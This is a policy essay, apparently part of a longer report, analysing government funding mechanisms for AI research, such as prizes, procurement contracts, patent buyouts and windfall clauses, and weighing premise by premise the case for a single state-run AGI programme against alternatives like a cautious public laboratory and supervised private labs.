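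| Tax on winnings | Firm | Firm | Less reason to cut corners, but also less reason to do the research |

### Paying for the neglected approach

In the earlier example of duplication, Ana and Ben both chose approach A (70% likely to be right) over approach B (30%) and expected $35 million each. Either would have expected only $30 million from switching to B. If the state pays Ana $6 million to try B, she expects $36 million and switches. Ben then has A to himself and expects $70 million. One of them is certain to find the solution, so the expected value to society rises from $70 million to $100 million.

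The state could instead promise Ana a bonus if B succeeds. The bonus would have to exceed $16.7 million, since she would have only a 30% chance of collecting it. The expected cost is the same, but she could not collect the bonus by pretending to work on B.

An offer open to both firms works badly because each would rather the other switched. If they decide independently, with the same chance of switching, a $6 million offer leaves each firm on A 98% of the time. A contract with one named firm avoids this problem.

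The state also needs a good idea of how promising each approach is.

| Chance that A is right | Payment needed to move one firm to B | Expected gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | None, since the firms already split up | None |
| 70% | $5 million | $30 million |
| 80% | $20 million | $20 million |
| 90% | $35 million | $10 million |

At 90%, taxpayers would pay more than the extra research was worth, although much of the money would simply move from them to Ana.

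A tax credit for all research would not separate the firms. Doubling the reward for a solution would make it harder to separate them, because Ana would lose $10 million by switching instead of $5 million. A 50% tax on the reward would cut her loss to $2.5 million, so a smaller payment would be enough to get her to switch.

*Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) argues that when everyone knows what the possible approaches are, a public sponsor can coordinate them better than the market by adjusting the funding for each. Its example is nuclear fusion, which has at least twenty approaches, almost all of them understood by 1952. When a Soviet design called the tokamak pulled ahead in the 1960s, funding elsewhere shifted towards it. By 1972, at least seventeen new tokamaks were finished or under construction outside the Soviet Union.

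Maurer and Scotchmer see this as researchers learning from shared evidence that private rivals might have hidden. It could also have been crowding, since no approach had achieved its goals by the time they wrote. Public money does not prevent duplication if the people spending it all favour the same approach.

Because AI companies conceal their dead ends, a government that funds work that looks different from theirs might pay for something one of them has already tried and dropped. Funding several teams may also bring less variety than it seems to, since Clancy and colleagues warn that approaches relying on the same scientific assumption are likely to fail together.

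### NASA's cargo flights

In the mid-2000s NASA gave one company, Kistler Aerospace, a contract to supply the International Space Station. After legal and procurement challenges, NASA replaced the contract with an open competition called Commercial Orbital Transportation Services. Companies designed their own vehicles, and NASA paid them a fixed price for each milestone they completed.

Paying for results can exclude a capable team that cannot afford to wait for the money, and milestone payments only partly solve this. NASA's Commercial Orbital Transportation Services program paid companies as they met milestones. SpaceX won $278 million in August 2006, according to SpaceNews. NASA also chose Rocketplane Kistler but later ended the agreement because the company had not raised enough private money, according to the encyclopedia article *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services*. Orbital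 Sciences joined in 2008.

By the end of fiscal year 2008, NASA had spent $290.1 million on the project, 95% of it on milestone payments, according to GAO, the US Congress's auditor. GAO reported in 2011 that, about two years later, both companies, SpaceX and Orbital, were behind schedule and the project had received another $300 million. SpaceX had first proposed a September 2008 flight for its Dragon spacecraft. Dragon reached the station in May 2012, and Orbital's Antares rocket made its test flight in April 2013, according to NASA's history of the programme.

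NASA also promised to buy the finished service. In December 2008 it awarded SpaceX $1.6 billion for 12 supply flights and Orbital $1.9 billion for eight, although neither company had launched its new system (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Criticized for Excessive Pre-Payments to Orbital for Cargo Flights to ISS*). NASA's inspector general later criticised the agency for paying Orbital more than $600 million before the company had fully demonstrated its rocket and spacecraft (SpaceNews). Paying in stages protects the state only if the company must show real progress to get each payment.

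Clancy and colleagues credit the programme with letting new companies such as SpaceX enter the business. Nobody ran a conventional programme alongside it, so we can't say how much money or time it saved. NASA could also see whether the cargo arrived, while a buyer of safe AI would have no equally clear way to check that the AI was safe.

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop frontier AI prototypes for national security. Such a contract could make part of the payment depend on passing safety tests, but the customer would have to choose tests that mattered.

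### Promising to buy a vaccine

In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of the covid-19 vaccine that Pfizer and BioNTech were developing, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine and the companies delivered it. It gave Moderna easier terms, offering up to $955 million for development and up to $1.525 billion for the first 100 million doses. Taxpayers would have lost the development money if Moderna's vaccine had failed, whereas the US government gave Pfizer no development money.

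The US government made large commitments to six vaccines, two from each of three technologies, which made it less likely that they would all fail for the same reason. In December 2020, US regulators authorised the vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna, which used the same technology. Sanofi and GSK delayed theirs that month because it had produced a weak immune response in older people. Buying from several companies also brought more doses while vaccines were scarce, so the others were useful even if one vaccine was best.

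In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to top up the price of a pneumococcal vaccine suited to poor countries, which companies would supply for no more than $3.50 a dose. *Prizes vs Patents*, an advocacy site's survey of the research, summarises a 2020 review by the economists Kremer, Levin and Snyder that associates the programme with more than 150 million children immunised and an estimated 700,000 lives saved. Coverage in poorer countries caught up with the global rate about five years faster than for a rotavirus vaccine without such a pledge.

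The pneumococcal vaccines were already in late development, so this is better evidence that a promise to buy speeds up production than that it leads to inventions. In both cases, clinical trials could measure whether a vaccine worked before the buyers paid. A government could similarly promise to buy an AI tool that finds security flaws if the tool passes a test on software whose flaws the government already knows.

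### Buying the patent and giving it away

In *Patent Buyouts*, Kremer (1998) proposed that governments buy patents and let everyone use the inventions. To set a price, the government would ask other firms to bid for the patent. Suppose the third-highest bid is $80 million, and the highest is usually 1.25 times the third. The patent is then worth about $100 million to a private owner. The government would double this to reflect the wider benefits and offer the inventor $200 million.

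If the inventor accepts, the government usually makes the invention free to use. In a few cases, chosen at random, it sells the patent to the highest bidder instead, so firms have a reason to bid what they think the patent is worth.

Kremer thought that doubling the price was cautious. The evidence suggested that research earned society at least twice what it earned the firm. Free use would raise the benefit by a quarter, and original research is worth about a third more than the average if a quarter of research money goes on copying existing products. Together these give

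$$2\times\frac{5}{4}\times\frac{4}{3}\approx3.33.$$

A buyout removes the profit from inventing around somebody else's patent, but it can attract too many firms to the original race. In the earlier example where each attempt costs 4, net value is highest, at 64, when the winner keeps 20% of the value. Raising that share to 40% brings in nine firms and lowers net value to 54. Maurer and Scotchmer warn that paying the full social value can cause a wasteful race.

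France bought the patent on daguerreotype photography in 1839 in exchange for pensions for Louis Daguerre and his partner. Within months, Daguerre's manual was available in a dozen languages, and other people were improving his chemistry and lenses. South Carolina agreed in 1802 to buy the rights to Eli Whitney's cotton gin for $50,000, but then stopped paying, sued to get its money back and had Whitney arrested, before reversing course in 1804. Inventors have less reason to invent if they expect a state to treat them this way.

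Kremer's main worry was that inventors would bribe firms to bid high. Abramowicz, in *Perfecting Patent Prizes*, argues that Kremer's scheme and other formulas for replacing patents are too flawed to be practical. Spulber (2014), in *Prices versus Prizes*, objects that market prices guide invention in ways that government prizes do not. Shavell and van Ypersele, in *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights*, are more favourable and would let inventors choose between a reward and a patent, but they see getting the information needed to set the reward as the main difficulty.

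AI companies protect their frontier models mainly through secrecy, so a government would have to buy the model or method itself. Buying a safety method and publishing it could help the slowest developers adopt it. Buying and publishing the most capable model would also give it to people who wanted to misuse it.

### Taking part of the winner's reward

A buyout raises the winner's reward, while a tax or a windfall clause lowers it. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. The clause was originally meant mainly to share the gains fairly, but it can also make a race safer, and Bova and colleagues found that the firms themselves can gain from it.

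Suppose two firms have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and know each other's position. Each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and considers it 40% as bad for the money to go to the chosen causes. The formulas of Bova and colleagues give these averages, where winning safely without a clause is worth 1:

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Value to each firm |
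|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.17 |
| Half | 49% | 0.28 |
| All | 0% | 0.60 |

The firms gain even when they pledge everything, because they value a lower risk of disaster more than the money. The clause would take effect only once every competitor had signed, so the first firm to join would not be at a disadvantage. Bova and colleagues find that firms have the most reason to join when the race is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to leave after learning who is ahead.

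The result in the last row is too optimistic, because the model gives each firm its capability for free. A real firm that had to give away the whole prize could not repay its investors, and a tax on winnings would also leave less to repay them. Either policy can reduce wasteful entry where firms keep a large share of the value, but can stop useful research where they keep little. A state can tax firms without their consent and could set a lower rate for safer AI, as Naudé and Dimitri proposed, but a firm outside the country might not have to pay.

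OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it reorganised in October 2025. The cap bound only OpenAI, so it did not reduce what rivals could win. A clause binding every company would be harder for any one of them to abandon.

### When nobody can check the quality

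A mathematical proof is one of the easiest results to buy. The government can specify the exact statement to be proved and pay whoever first delivers a proof that a computer accepts. If the government refused to pay, a court could settle the dispute. Such a prize could still, in effect, pay for the same work twice, because two teams might spend years on it and finish hours apart, like the two companies that proved VP ≠ VNP. The prize would also add little if companies were already spending enough on the problem.

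Some practical AI results are nearly as easy to check. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built AI systems to find and repair software flaws. The organisers had planted flaws, so they could measure what each system found. The winning team received $4 million in August 2025.

Prizes reward whatever the rules measure. Maurer and Scotchmer describe the air races of the early 1930s, in which the dominant aircraft, the Gee Bee, was very fast but lethal. They also mention a $30 million prize, announced in 1992, for an efficient refrigerator. The winner had to sell 250,000 units by 1997, and Whirlpool received nothing because it sold only 200,000.

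Sometimes the buyer can recognise quality but could not prove it in court. It can then promise to give the whole prize to somebody, so it cannot save money by rejecting every entry. It can also agree a price with each firm before work starts and later buy only the product it prefers. The US Air Force did something similar in the 1970s, when it paid two companies to build prototypes and then held a flying competition.

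Competition keeps the price down in such a contest, but it can leave the product undeveloped or lead firms to duplicate each other's work. Suppose a product is worth 100 to the buyer and costs either of two firms 40 to develop. In the equilibrium that Maurer and Scotchmer describe, each firm stays out 40% of the time, so neither develops the product 16% of the time and both do 36% of the time.

Even these contests would fail for "safe AGI", because the buyer could not tell at delivery whether the system was safe. A dangerous fault might appear only after the system became more capable or gained control of something important. Clancy and colleagues use AI safety as their example of a problem that a government can name but cannot specify a solution to.

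Suppose a system that is really safe costs $60 million to develop, while one that merely looks safe costs $20 million. The prize is $100 million. A developer that does the safety work earns $40 million. If tests catch an unsafe system with probability $d$, a developer that skips it expects $80 million minus $100 million times $d$. The safety work therefore pays only if

$$d>40\%.$$

A larger prize would make weaker tests sufficient, but no prize is large enough if the tests detect nothing. In a race, a developer that skipped the safety work might also finish first, and might even believe its system was safe.

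Abramowicz suggests awarding prizes long after the work is done and letting inventors sell their claims to the prize in the meantime. The delay could suit a safety method, since judges could see after five years whether it still worked on stronger models, but it would not suit AGI itself, because refusing to pay after a catastrophe would help nobody.

A government can instead pay for attempts. Clancy and colleagues recommend research contracts, joint ventures and actively managed programmes when the government can name the problem and identify capable teams but cannot specify the solution. The UK's AI Security Institute did this in July 2025 when it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control.

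Grants may seem easy to abuse, since the researcher has the money before doing the work. Maurer and Scotchmer show how the prospect of future grants can keep researchers honest. If a project costs $c$, a researcher has $\lambda$ good ideas a year and the interest rate is $r$, the grant must be at least

$$c\left(1+\frac{r}{\lambda}\right).$$

Suppose a project costs $100,000, the interest rate is 10%, and a researcher who takes a grant without doing the work loses all future funding. Someone who has a good idea every two years will do the work for a grant of $120,000, while someone who has one every ten years needs $200,000. A grant of $150,000 is therefore enough to get the more creative researcher to do the work, but the other would take the money and not do it. The funder doesn't have to measure the value of each result, but it must notice when a researcher has not done the work. If the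 research is risky, it must also avoid punishing researchers who did the work and failed.

### Computers for academic research

A grant is of limited use to university researchers who cannot get enough chips. Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure* says that Stanford University had only several hundred of what were then Nvidia's latest chips, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of that year. It argues that the government should build computing facilities for academics, partly because companies publish less of their research than they used to.

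In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began piloting the National AI Research Resource, which subsidised researchers' use of commercial cloud computing. A task force estimated that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Hyperdimensional argued that publicly owned computers would be better in the long run because renting costs more. It also favoured a federal programme over CalCompute, a proposed Californian one, partly because states might otherwise bid against one another for scarce chips.

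The full programme would cost about $433 million a year, roughly 1% of Anthropic's annualised spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Academics could not train a rival to the best commercial models on that budget, but they could study open-weight models, develop better safety tests and try approaches that the companies had passed over. They would also have less reason than a company to hide failed approaches, though those seeking another grant may still prefer to publish successes.

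When a state provides computing power for research, researchers choose their own approach and taxpayers bear the cost of failure. This does nothing to slow the race between AI companies, and some of the research might help them build more capable models sooner.

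## The argument for one state-coordinated programme, premise by premise

Grants, prizes and contracts leave the companies racing each other. Some people would rather end the race by putting frontier AI research into a single programme directed by the government.

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could handle superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expects the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He also writes in the essay that he would almost never advocate heavy government involvement in industry, as Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

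In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. But its more detailed advice was to give long-term contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so private firms might still have done most of the work.

Other proposals are for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many governments fund together. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, suggested in July 2024 that Europe pool its AI resources in a similar way.

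The 2026 calls for state involvement were mostly about ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, asked who would own and control the technology and who would benefit. President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that any public bailout of the industry should end in public ownership. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, also propose public ownership only if the companies fail in the market. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would have the government take the companies without compensation under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry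 for national defence.

A government could own half of each company without merging them, though it would have less reason than other shareholders to want them to compete. In the earlier example of two approaches to a problem, Ana's switch to the neglected approach lost her $5 million and gained Ben $35 million. Someone who owned half of each firm would gain $15 million from the switch, and could vote for it.

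The case for a single programme needs more than a complaint about who gets the profits. It rests on roughly five premises:

1. Most of the value lies in the best result.
2. Pooling computing power, staff and findings produces a better best result than dividing them.
3. One programme can still pursue several approaches.
4. A state counts harms that firms ignore.
5. A state can be trusted with the winner's power.

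Someone who mainly fears a catastrophe could argue from the last two premises alone. They would then want a programme that was safer than the companies, even if it was worse at research.

### Premise 1: most of the value lies in the best result

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, which would make second place worth little. The premise that only the best result counts also holds, for different reasons, for mathematical proofs and for safety methods that anyone can copy.

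*The Commanding Heights* (Manidis and Roberts, 2026) argues that new frontier models become commodities within months. Manidis and Roberts expect the lasting wealth to go to whoever controls something that AI has to pass through before it is useful. They note that Gutenberg went insolvent and that the people who made the great railway fortunes did not build locomotives.

This is a good argument about where to invest, but who profits is a separate question from how much society gains. The printing press was worth a great deal to people who never paid Gutenberg anything. If the inventor of the best model keeps little of its value, that strengthens the case for public funding.

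The argument weakens Aschenbrenner's version more. If rivals can match the best model within months, a government that wins the race gets only a few months' advantage. It might do a lot in that time, such as finding flaws in another country's software, but the advantage would last only if the leader could use its AI to keep pulling further ahead. The military case for the premise therefore depends on a permanent lead, which nobody has yet had.

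### Premise 2: pooling produces a better best result

Suppose three companies have equal numbers of chips, and each has a different secret method that halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality. If they merge, they can use three times as many chips to train one model. Each also learns the two methods it lacked, which together cut the computing power needed by a factor of four, so the merged company can train its best model with the equivalent of twelve times as much computing power as each company had alone.

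If better methods normally cut the computing power needed by a factor of four each year, the merger gains about 21 months of progress. Sharing secrets accounts for 12 of those months and pooling chips for the rest. The companies get this gain only once, and it is smaller if they have all discovered the same methods.

Algorithmic secrets may matter more than chips. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, the level above which a 2023 US order, since revoked, required developers to report to the government. A programme that pooled chips for one enormous training run could therefore gain less than the comparison with the Manhattan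 Project suggests.

But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to test new methods as well as to train the final model, and a pooled programme could run more of these tests without repeating those that failed elsewhere.

Pooling also has a drawback when only the best result counts. If three separate teams each produce a result equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the best of the three averages 75, while a single team's result averages 50. A merger that left one team would have to raise that team's average by half to match the three.

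Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) suggests that investing in public expertise could create a more affordable, mission-driven staff. Lockwood, who has worked on government supercomputing, calls this "patently absurd", because leading AI companies pay far more than taxpayers would consider affordable. He thinks talented people will keep leaving government until it offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people.

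A programme could avoid government pay scales by leaving the researchers at private companies and directing their work through contracts, but it would then pay market rates. Three laboratories with computing budgets like Anthropic's would cost about $120 billion a year, more than half of what the US government now spends on all research and development. Sales could cover much of that, as they do now, if the programme kept selling its best models.

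A merger would also put all the secrets in one place, so a thief who broke in would get all three companies' methods instead of just one. One place might be easier to guard than three, and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing their models. But a government could give that help to several companies without merging them.

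The AI Now Institute argues that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive. Sceptics are right that a bigger organisation can do worse research. The better argument for pooling is that it lets researchers share knowledge, but companies could share some of that knowledge, especially about safety and failed methods, while remaining separate.

### Premise 3: one programme can still pursue several approaches

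A single owner has no rival to win the prize, so it can put one team on each approach instead of putting everyone on the one most likely to work. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government project have a separate team for each safety research agenda, because nobody knows which will work. The teams would meet regularly and could merge if one direction looked particularly promising.

But the same people would choose all the agendas, so if they wrongly rejected an idea, no team would pursue it. Independent funders decide separately, so one might support an idea that another rejects.

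Suppose one in ten research ideas is good. A good idea is worth 100 and every attempt costs 4. A funder backs a good idea 30% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. If several funders back the same idea, their attempts succeed or fail together, so the extra attempts are wasted. The table gives the averages per ten ideas.

| Who decides | Chance that somebody backs the good idea | Total spending | Net value |
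|---|---|---|---|
| One funder | 30% | 4.8 | 25.2 |
| Five funders who judge independently | 83% | 24.0 | 59.2 |
| Five funders who all think alike | 30% | 24.0 | 6.0 |

Five independent funders waste more money on bad ideas than a single funder does, and they duplicate one another's work, but they are still much better because they seldom all miss the good idea. Five funders who think alike, however, are worse than one. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz found in 1986 that an organisation accepts more projects, both good and bad, when any one of several people can approve them than when everyone must agree.

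R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes markets as a process of discovery, which nationalisation would replace with officials choosing which firms and technical solutions to support. That is a fair description of the first row. But today's AI companies may be closer to the third row than the second, since they sell similar products, hire from one another and all build large language models. If so, merging them would lose less variety than this objection implies.

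A government could also create the second row inside one programme by giving five research directors separate budgets and forbidding anyone to overrule them. Heads of research have often found it hard to leave such budgets alone. The director whose approach is behind will look wasteful, particularly in a race, and shutting that team down will look like good management. Hastings-Woodhouse's examples of separate safety agendas include "Superalignment", from OpenAI, and "Constitutional AI", from Anthropic, two companies whose leaders had split partly over how to develop AI safely. A single programme might not have produced both agendas, although it could inherit them.

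The premise could therefore hold, but it is fragile. It would be more believable if the law fixed the separate budgets for several years, so that the programme's leaders couldn't reverse the arrangement the first time one team pulled ahead.

### Premise 4: a state counts harms that firms ignore

When Ana skipped safety tests in the earlier example, she raised her company's chance of winning a $10 billion prize by five percentage points, a gain worth $500 million. She counted the company's $200 million share of the expected harm but ignored the $10 billion that fell on everyone else.

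A government in her place would count more of it, though not necessarily all. The US has about 26% of the world's economic output and 4.2% of its people (Bostrom 2025, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*). If outsiders' losses were proportional to output, a US government that cared only about Americans would count $2.6 billion of the $10 billion, plus the company's $200 million. That is far more than $500 million, so the government would run the tests. Even if losses were proportional to population, it would count $620 million in total and still run them.

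This is the best argument for the premise because it doesn't require the government to be generous, though it does require the government to value winning no more than a company does. If skipping the tests causes losses of $2.8 billion and raises the chance of winning by five percentage points, a government would skip them if it valued winning at more than $56 billion. Winning gives a company a market worth $10 billion, but a defence ministry might value it far more if it thought the result would decide a war.

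The Commission recommended a programme dedicated to "racing". *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025) predicts that governments would be more patient than companies and would leave fewer developers who could act recklessly. But it also predicts that government control would make the race more hostile, because countries with a history of distrust would replace companies as competitors.

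Elected leaders have short horizons too. Suppose a hidden fault has a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster. The chance that it does so within 30 years is 45%, but the chance that it does so while a leader with four years left is still in office is only 8%. Voters and generals, meanwhile, can see the drawbacks of delay at once.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a measure of how the company's models had improved since GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's. Kaplan says laboratories rarely share such data. A classified programme would have even less reason to share it, and outside researchers would have nothing to criticise.

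Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a government should centralise AGI development, but proposes seven features that would make such a project safer.

| Feature | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Make technical teams report regularly, after each set increase in computing power, and when a model shows certain capabilities |
| Pause protocols | Let both staff and leaders stop the work, and require a case for safety before each new stage |
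| Board oversight | Give technical experts legal power to block new training runs or wider permissions for AI systems |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team estimate the risk of catastrophe and another manage it |
| Geopolitics division | Track foreign projects and prepare for crises, including theft and attempts to seize power from inside |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries are obeying a future agreement to limit AI |
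| Automated research plan | Limit what AI systems may do in speeding up research, and plan how to use them for safety |

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities, similar to the one the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, that system cut the usual time to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A researcher who disagreed with a safety decision could also have a representative argue the case, so that the project's leaders would not learn the researcher's name.

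Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to remain free to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if the evidence shows that nobody can do it safely. This may be the hardest feature to keep, because an organisation that exists to build AGI before its rivals would have to announce that it should stop trying, and the officials who had asked for its budget would have to agree.

A state programme with these features could plausibly be safer than the companies. But state control does not guarantee these features, and Congress could impose most of them on private laboratories.

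### Premise 5: a state can be trusted with the winner's power

If one organisation is going to control a superintelligent AI, many people would prefer an elected government to a company's chief executive. Ackerman treats AI as a contest over sovereignty that the public must win. Aschenbrenner trusts the US constitution to restrain the government because "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years" (quoted in Dubach).

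Two hundred years without a collapse is less reassuring than it sounds. Even if the yearly chance of a collapse were 1.5%, a run that long would happen about one time in 20, and the chance of a collapse over the next twenty years would be about 26%. The true risk has probably been lower, but we can't tell from the record alone that it is low enough for an irreversible decision.

Governments have also always needed people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak documents, and taxpayers can stop paying, which has made it risky for a president to ignore the courts or Congress. A government with AI that could do these people's jobs would not need their cooperation, so the old checks might fail in the situation the premise is about.

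Rose Hadshar and co-authors asked in 2024 whether there should be just one Western AGI project. They found it unclear whether merging the Western projects would reduce racing overall, because it could increase rivalry with China. They also found it unclear whether merging would make secrets safer, because one project would be a bigger target. The effect on power seemed clearer. They leaned against a single project because, with several, each can expose the others' abuses and no single group controls the best AI.

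Several private developers would not be a reliable check either. If one of them gained a permanent lead, it would have no rival and would not answer to voters. But the government could still regulate that company, at least at first, whereas in a single state programme it would be regulating itself.

Bostrom adds that US control would leave out 95.8% of the world's people, even if the programme remained democratic. He compares this with private ownership using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If a fraction $p$ of the world's people share something equally and the rest get none, the coefficient is $1-p$, or about 0.96 for a programme whose gains are shared equally among Americans alone. He guesses that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92, so private shareholding would spread the gains slightly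 more evenly.

The comparison is rough because nobody measures worldwide share ownership precisely and a government could choose to share its gains abroad. Still, it shows that "public" ownership by one country includes only a limited part of the world's public.

The first and last premises are also in tension. If the first AGI brings a permanent lead, there is a strong reason to care who wins, but the last premise is hardest to believe, because there would be no later chance to correct a government that misused it. The winner has little power to abuse if leads stay short, but then there is also little reason to create a single programme to win.

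### What the nuclear analogy leaves out

Much of the proposals' appeal comes from comparison with the atomic bomb project. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks), argues that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks people have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself.

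In the US, the president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons. Gibbons finds this a useful analogy for AI companies, whose heads also make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. But nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. A missile does its damage within about half an hour, while an AI company releases a product that other people may later use to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

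Most Americans are uncomfortable with one person having sole authority over nuclear weapons, and some members of Congress have proposed limits on that authority, so nuclear weapons are an odd analogy to use in favour of giving the president control of AI. Doing so would move control from a few chief executives, who each have part of it, to one official with much more.

The bomb is also a poor guide to how well a government could keep AI to itself. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* points out that governments greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, moderately slowed the spread of missiles, and tried and failed to control cryptography. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and hide, whereas cryptography needs only knowledge and an ordinary computer. Frontier AI is in between because it needs many advanced chips, but it becomes more like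 cryptography the more its progress depends on algorithms.

The wartime government also did not have to take over an existing business, whereas frontier AI already has investors, employees who can resign, and customers who depend on it every day. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that AGI is coming and will be essential to military competition, but disputes that the government will take over AI research as a result. Armed forces also rely on aircraft, which they mostly buy from companies.

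### Weaker designs

A government could try to get some of the benefits without putting everything into one programme. The main options compare roughly as follows:

| Design | Pools chips and findings | Independent judges of what to try | Who should count the harm to others | Who can check the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state programme | Yes | Only if the law protects them | The government | Courts, Congress and voters |
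| Cautious public laboratory beside private ones | No | Yes | The public laboratory, for its own work | Other developers and the government |
| Open global investment, one company | Mostly | Up to the company | Regulators and shareholders | The government and shareholders |
| Supervised private laboratories | Only what the rules require | Yes | The supervisor | Other developers and the supervisor |

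### A public laboratory that does not race

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that cautious public entry can improve welfare in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety before speed could be a safer route to AGI and make private competitors more careful.

The simplified version of their model, in which firms shared a fixed pool of resources, helps to show when this works. Each firm's best choice turns out to be

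$$s=\frac{1-U}{4},$$

where $s$ is the share of its resources that it puts into speed, which is also the chance that its AGI would be catastrophic, and $U$ is what it expects to get from the race, with later outcomes counting for less. A firm with good prospects has more to lose, so it takes more care.

The next case adds a public laboratory with its own resources. It would take ten years on average to reach AGI by itself, and its AGI would have a 5% chance of being catastrophic. If its AGI were safe, the laboratory might keep the benefits from the firms, or share them so that each firm gains half as much as it would from being the first to build a safe AGI.

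| | Two firms: risk from each firm's AGI | Two firms: overall risk | Ten firms: risk from each firm's AGI | Ten firms: overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public laboratory | 22.1% | 22.1% | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Laboratory keeps the benefits | 23.3% | 17.8% | 28.4% | 22.3% |
| Laboratory shares the benefits | 19.8% | 14.8% | 25.1% | 19.4% |

The overall risk, meaning the chance that the first AGI is catastrophic, whoever builds it, falls in every case, mainly because the careful laboratory sometimes wins. The laboratory's effect on the private firms depends on their prospects. When there are two firms, they expect to benefit from the race, so they hurry slightly more if a laboratory that shares nothing might win instead. Ten firms expect the race to leave them worse off, and they slow down even if the laboratory shares nothing. If it promises to share, the firms slow down in both cases,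 because being beaten is then less bad for them.

A government that wanted to calm private rivals should therefore promise in advance to share the laboratory's results. It would also have to keep the laboratory cautious, because a laboratory under pressure to catch up could join the race itself.

The laboratory must also have a real chance of winning, or the firms will ignore it. Lockwood thinks it is unrealistic for government to compete directly with the largest AI companies, even for safety research, and would rather see partnerships with them. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator wants a public option for other reasons as well. It would give the government an independent source of AI, and staff who understood the technology well enough to judge what contractors were selling. A cheaper laboratory could provide those benefits, since they don't require the best model in the world, but it wouldn't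 do much to slow the race.

### Shares instead of a state project

In Bostrom's "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI under government rules, and people and governments around the world can buy their shares. He describes it as close to the present arrangement and offers it for comparison with proposals modelled on the Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat, the international satellite organisation.

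The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares. Companies could put some of their data centres in other countries, which could seize those centres if the host broke its promise. In the version with a single company, the government could also waive antitrust enforcement and help the company buy its competitors.

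Bostrom expects investors to defend the company's property rights because they would lose money if a government took it over. Foreign rivals would have less reason to race if they could own part of the winner. He also thinks existing property law could be more reliable than a new institution designed in a hurry.

Sharing profits widely does not necessarily share control. In Bostrom's illustration, 1% of a company's shares carry 1,000 votes each and the rest carry one, so the owners of that 1% have 91% of the votes. He would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but founders and governments may insist on keeping control.

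The model also gives shareholders no direct reason to consider harm to people who own no shares, and relies mostly on government regulation to address it. Several companies under this model would still face pressure to race. Having only one would remove that pressure but create a private monopoly that the government has promised never to take over. If AGI turned out to be as powerful as Aschenbrenner expects, the government might regret that promise or break it.

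### Supervised private laboratories

Close supervision would keep the companies separate and let the government impose a common rule on them. The US government may already have some of the legal powers this would require. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that under the Defense Production Act it can make companies accept contracts necessary for national defence and can control the distribution of essential supplies. A literal reading of the Act might even let the government take up so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether it could do so without the approval of Congress or the courts is disputed.

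Supervision can start with much less than that. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* gives the example of a couple of officials who visit each leading laboratory and ask to follow its progress, with an implicit threat of legal action. This would be quick and cheap, but the public could not see what the officials had asked for, or whether they had used the threat to get something else.

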